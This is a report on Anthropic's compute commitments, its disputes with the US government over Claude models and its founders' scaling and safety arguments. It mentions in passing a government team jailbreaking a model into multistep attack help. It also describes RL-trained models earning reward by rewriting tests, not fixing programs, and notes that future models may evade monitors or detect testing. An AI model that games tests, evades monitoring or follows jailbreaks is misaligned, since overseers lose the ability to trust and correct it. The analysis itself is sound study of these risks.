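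Using three families of chips requires a great deal of repeated engineering. Each kind of chip has its own memory layout, its own way of connecting to its neighbours and its own compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. Engineers write finely tuned code for the few operations that take up most of the time, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, and code tuned for one chip may run slowly on another or not at all. Anthropic therefore needs several versions of that code and people who understand each. It must also check that Claude gives answers of the same quality on all the chips. Brown had dealt with an earlier form of this work on GPT-3, when the problem was spreading one model over many chips of the same kind.

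Such checks can fail. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made some of Claude's answers worse for several weeks. One, a bug in the TPU compiler, could make the system drop the most probable next token. Another, a mistake in setting up TPU servers, sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The faults produced different symptoms on different platforms, so engineers struggled to diagnose them.

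### What the compute will cost

Brown's organisation has a large amount of compute to put to use. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-offering documents of October 26, 2026 list $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, puts the company's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

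The $417 billion covers leases, which are agreements to rent particular equipment or sites. Mowshowitz's $800 billion is an estimate of everything Anthropic has agreed to pay for compute, and presumably includes cloud services, for which a customer buys computing capacity without renting specific machines. The news site PPC Land has put the company's compute contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft at $269 billion. Some of those contracts may also count as leases, but even if none do, adding them to the $417 billion gives $686 billion, well short of Mowshowitz's estimate.

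Either figure is very large for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz notes that its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is nearly twelve years of revenue. Anthropic will spread the payments over many years and expects to grow quickly, but the contracts are still a bet that demand for Claude will keep rising steeply. Mowshowitz thinks the company will need even more compute than the contracts cover.

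In spring 2026 Anthropic announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPUs, for several gigawatts of new TPU capacity from 2027. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Most of the chips will be in the United States. Anthropic called the agreement its "most significant compute commitment to date" and said Amazon was still its main cloud provider and training partner.

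Anthropic can pay for some of this with debt, according to contracts attached to its share offering. Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, which are promises to repay later, instead of cash for the quarterly rent on chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of certain terms. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so at 9%, $1 billion of rent paid this way would grow to about $1.31 billion after three years.

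Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets, which are redacted in the published contracts. The same few companies sell Anthropic its chips, lend it money and own part of it. This arrangement let a young company obtain far more compute than it could have bought with cash, but it also concentrates the risk. If Claude's sales fell short, Google could withhold money while Anthropic still had rent to pay.

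Nothing public shows how much of this Brown negotiated himself. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, spoke for the company when it announced the Google and Broadcom agreement.

### Brown in Washington

In 2026 Brown also replaced Dario Amodei as Anthropic's main contact with the Trump administration, according to 정. His first known negotiation in that role was with the Pentagon, over how the military could use Claude. The talks broke down when the Pentagon decided that Anthropic's conditions infringed on its authority. In late February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic sued in March.

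The next dispute was over Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Days after their release in early June, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no practical way to check every user's nationality, so it shut off both models worldwide, Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*.

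The government was worried about jailbreaks, which are ways of tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. A British government team had got malicious answers from Fable 5 within a few hours, and after two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. But according to the *Wall Street Journal*, the order followed a warning from Amazon, Anthropic's main supplier of compute. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials that the company's researchers had used Fable 5 to get information that could help with cyberattacks.

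Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said officials had given it only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the White House had first asked Amodei to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic disputed his account.

The government backed down in two stages. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for trusted cyber defenders while Fable 5 stayed off, Constantin (2026) reported on June 27 in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*. Three days later, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models after a security review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Access began to return on July 1, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts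 export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

Brown played a key part in persuading the White House and the Commerce Department to lift the controls, 정 writes. What he offered or argued is not public, so it is hard to separate his influence from the effect of the review's results. But the administration clearly wanted to deal with him afterwards. In early September he appeared on stage with Lutnick at a meeting of G20 innovation ministers in North Carolina and praised President Trump's support for data centres. Lutnick said Anthropic had changed its position and repaired its relationship with the government.

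That support matters to Brown's main job because Anthropic needs power and sites for the chips it has agreed to rent. This may be one reason the compute chief, rather than a professional lobbyist, ended up in this role. Shultz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand*, a newsletter article hostile to the company's politics, cites another explanation from the *Wall Street Journal*, that Brown gets on with the administration because he is a Republican.

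By mid-September Brown had also discussed AI risks on a video call with Lutnick and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Bloomberg reported the call three days after Amodei publicly urged that frontier AI be developed more slowly, a proposal Trump rejected. According to Shultz's October article, Brown and Amodei both attended Trump's meeting with technology executives to agree on an AI safety accord. Despite the better relations, the Pentagon dispute was still in court in mid-September.

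## The argument that scaling makes safety research urgent

Amodei's call for slower development came from the head of a company with several hundred billion dollars of computing power on order. Anthropic's founders have long argued that the danger and the building go together. Their argument starts from the scaling results and is spread over several texts and talks:

1. A model's general ability rises predictably with scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown made this case with Deep Ganguli and other Anthropic colleagues in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022).
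2. Scale will keep growing. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), a company text that none of the three signed, Anthropic expected the compute behind the largest models to rise about a thousandfold in five years. Brown said on *Lightcone* in August 2025 that spending on compute for advanced AI was roughly tripling each year.
3. Very capable systems will therefore arrive soon. Kaplan told a Y Combinator audience in June 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. If that continued, AI would move from tasks that take people hours to tasks that take weeks, months or years.
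4. Safety methods are not ready. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views* that nobody yet knew how to make very powerful systems "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless".
5. Researchers have to develop and test those methods on frontier models, because some dangers, and some remedies, appear only in large models. This step also comes from *Core Views*.

A person can accept that the danger is near and the methods are poor but still deny that the world needs another company building frontier models. Most of the serious disagreement is about that last step, though the earlier steps have problems too.

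### What the curves leave out

The three founders themselves pointed out the main weakness in the claim that scaling is predictable. Their 2022 paper with Ganguli and other colleagues explains that loss falls smoothly with scale, but particular skills can appear abruptly, as three-digit addition did in GPT-3. They thought this made large models hard to govern, because predictable returns attract investment in models whose skills, and therefore harms, are hard to foresee.

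Nobody had closed this gap by late 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss (recorded in Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This ignorance is a good reason to test every new model closely, but it also weakens any claim about when a particular danger will arrive.

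The forecast of ever larger training runs also needs amending, partly because of what McCandlish revealed in a rare public disclosure on December 4, 2026. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), he said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which is about 320 times GPT-3's compute. In *Core Views*, Anthropic guessed that the best models of early 2023 already used about 50 times GPT-3's compute, and its forecast implied a further increase of about 60 times by early 2026. Most of the 2026 Claude models used no more than about six times the compute of those early 2023 models. The comparison is rough, since the forecast was about the largest models from any company, but the newer Claude models are far more capable than anything from 2023. Much of the improvement that Anthropic had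 expected from larger training runs came instead from better training methods and more RL.

So powerful systems may well arrive as soon as the founders expected, with raw scale contributing less than they assumed. Kaplan had allowed for this in his 2025 talk, where he said RL had its own scaling trends. He still thinks compute may be the most important resource in AI research, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report.

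### Building frontier models in order to study them

*Constitutional AI* (2022), which has Kaplan as last author, is some evidence that safety research needs large models. In its method, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and later learns from AI judgments of which answer is better. The method depends on those judgments being good, and in the paper's tests, larger models were better at choosing the more helpful, honest or harmless of two answers.

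This shows that researchers need access to large models, but not that they need to build them. Independent groups can study a company's models, although the company decides how much they see and publish.

Building frontier models may also make the danger worse, since every new developer gives the others a reason to hurry. Anthropic acknowledged this trade-off in *Core Views*. It said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, then released it once the gap with other public models had narrowed. This was real restraint, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and became the market leader. But Anthropic no longer holds back in this way and now regularly releases models at the frontier.

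Amodei (2026) now gives a different answer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argues that staying out would leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while a careful company that succeeds commercially can start a "race to the top" in which AI companies compete on safety. There is some evidence for such a race, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own safety frameworks after Anthropic published its RSP. But Amodei wrote the essay because he had concluded that models were improving too fast for the precautions to keep up, so setting a good example had not been enough.

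The argument also serves the interests of Kaplan, McCandlish and Brown. They co-founded Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it listed in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company's growth depends on ever better models. Self-interest doesn't make a claim false, and a rival laboratory confirmed the central scaling result. The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, above all the judgment that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race. Amodei replies that the company has tried to put "prudence over profit", and has argued for regulation even when that brought accusations of hype or of trying to capture the regulators.

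### Letting AI train itself

Kaplan has been most specific about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces stronger AI systems. In December 2025 he told the *Guardian* that humanity would have to decide by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027, whether to let AI train itself. He called this the "ultimate risk". An AI about as capable as a person would make a more capable one, which would make another, and nobody knows where the process would end. Kaplan was fairly optimistic about keeping AI aligned with human interests up to roughly human ability, but much less sure about what would happen beyond it. He worried that people would lose control of the systems and that someone would use them to seize power. He also thought the process could greatly speed up medical and other scientific research if it went well.

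Developments in 2026 look more like a gradual handover than the single, foreseeable choice that the word "decide" suggests. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October at the company's invitation. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The speed-up estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if models from other labs are included.

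Outsiders cannot check much of this. The nonprofit METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sensible reason for a company worried about a race, but it is also convenient for Anthropic as a competitor.

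The redactions would matter less if Anthropic's public account had been fuller. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called exceeding two plausible. The public wording was accurate but made the speed-up sound smaller than Anthropic thought it might be. The company did not immediately comment on METR's findings.

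In its share-offering document of October 2026, Anthropic also set out a plan for "closing the loop", in which Claude helps to build the next Claude. Six weeks later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". The two statements are compatible if people keep real control over the loop. But the plan's safety depends on how strict the oversight is, and "oversight" could mean anything from approving every experiment to reading a weekly summary.

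### A shared limit on loss

Kaplan's article replied to Pachocki, who had proposed that AI developers adopt shared limits based on loss and other measurements. No developer would train a model past the first limit until people had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The developers would then agree on the next limit.

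OpenAI's figures suggested some urgency. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the company's pretraining loss on a sample of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Mowshowitz notes that the sample was small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the acceleration is a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz himself doubts it. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic to publish its own curve, and Kaplan did so four days later.

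Kaplan welcomed the proposal and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. In Faisal's headline, Anthropic says the limit "won't work", which is stronger than what Kaplan wrote.

The most important is that pretraining loss takes no account of RL. Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

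| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model with a low loss is at least fairly capable, but one with a higher loss may also be capable.

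The evidence is persuasive but comes from a favourable period. All seven models came out between May 2024 and April 2025, when, as Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving and nearly all its progress came from later stages of training. OpenAI's loss has fallen quickly since then. The drop of 0.028 between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 would take about two months at the 2026 rate. Loss may therefore be a better guide to today's models than it was to those seven, though it still doesn't measure whatever RL adds.

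The second drawback is that developers could cheat. A developer can train a model so that its loss looks worse but it is just as capable, and Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing, 凤凰网 reports. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), published two days before his article, gave an extreme example. If a model never produces the letter Z, it gives every Z a probability of zero, and its loss is infinite. Auditors would notice that, but subtler tricks might be enough. If a model gave one token in 500 a probability of one in a million, its average loss would rise by about 0.026, which is nearly the difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

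Even honest developers would struggle to compare their numbers. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers the loss per token. If a word has a total loss of 1.8, a model that splits it into two tokens averages 0.9 per token and one that splits it into three averages 0.6, though both predicted the word equally well. Kaplan warned readers to compare only the shapes of the two companies' curves. An outside body could probably fix this by testing every model on the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

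The third drawback Kaplan sees in a limit on pretraining is that it would push developers towards RL, which he thinks may be riskier. RL rewards whatever the grader accepts. A model trained to make a program pass a set of tests can earn the same reward by rewriting the tests as by fixing the program. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic uses thousands of such training tasks and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

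Kaplan and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Larsen, Lifland and Westover work, both see RL as a large gap in the plan. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that RL alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They consider the limit incomplete but still worth having as a first standard that developers could extend, while Kaplan worries that it could make matters worse. Who is right depends on how much more dangerous RL is than pretraining for the same gain in ability, which nobody has measured. Kaplan described his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an AI-written Japanese summary.

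Larsen and colleagues put more weight on a different problem they call overhang. Developers under a limit would keep finding better training methods without using them on bigger runs. If somebody stole the methods or a company broke the agreement, progress could speed up suddenly. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic raised a similar concern. The AI Futures Project would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well. It still supports Pachocki's plan as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary slowdown would give more time.

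### What Kaplan would measure instead

Kaplan proposes tracking, alongside loss, a model's overall ability after all its training, its skill at evading the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants external auditors inside the labs, since the most capable models may never be released. Training compute alone would be a poor substitute for these measures. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen below that threshold.

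This describes the danger better than loss alone, but each measure is harder to determine precisely. An Effective Altruism Forum essay, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the Epoch index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the assumptions behind the scale. This criticism doesn't affect Kaplan's comparison of GPT-4.5 and o3, which depends only on their order. But anyone setting a limit would have to justify stopping development at 170 rather than 180. Tests are also having trouble keeping up with models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found this for abilities relevant to AI research. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, which would make a test of evasion especially hard to trust. METR had 11 weeks of unusual access, and its estimate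 of the research speed-up still ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

Kaplan suggests combining his measures with Amodei's proposal for a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, a developer would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research. This rule acts directly on the self-improvement loop, and an auditor inside the company could check compliance without an agreed scale of intelligence.

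### The promise to pause and the delayed run

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards did not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and promises to consider a delay mainly when it is leading the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

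Kaplan defended the change in an interview with *Time*, saying that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". He presented the decision as a practical response to weak regulation and an immature science of testing, and denied that Anthropic had given in to commercial pressure. His reasoning follows from the belief that a careful developer must stay at the frontier. It also weakens any promise to stop, because a developer can nearly always point to a competitor, and that competitor can make the same argument.

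Yet nine months later Anthropic did slow down alone. On November 30 Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. He said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January, ABC News reported. He called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, so investors apparently did not see the delay as a serious threat to profits.

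Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and argues that the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of AI developers and the societies that govern AI. The two disagree mainly about how long alignment will take, which neither the scaling laws nor METR's figures can settle.

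One commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, doubted that the delay was much of a sacrifice and asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on their later training. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from improving abilities to safety work, which would be a real sacrifice. Amodei's paragraph on the delay mentions only pretraining. If the chips go to RL in the meantime, Anthropic will have made the same shift that Kaplan warned about four days later.
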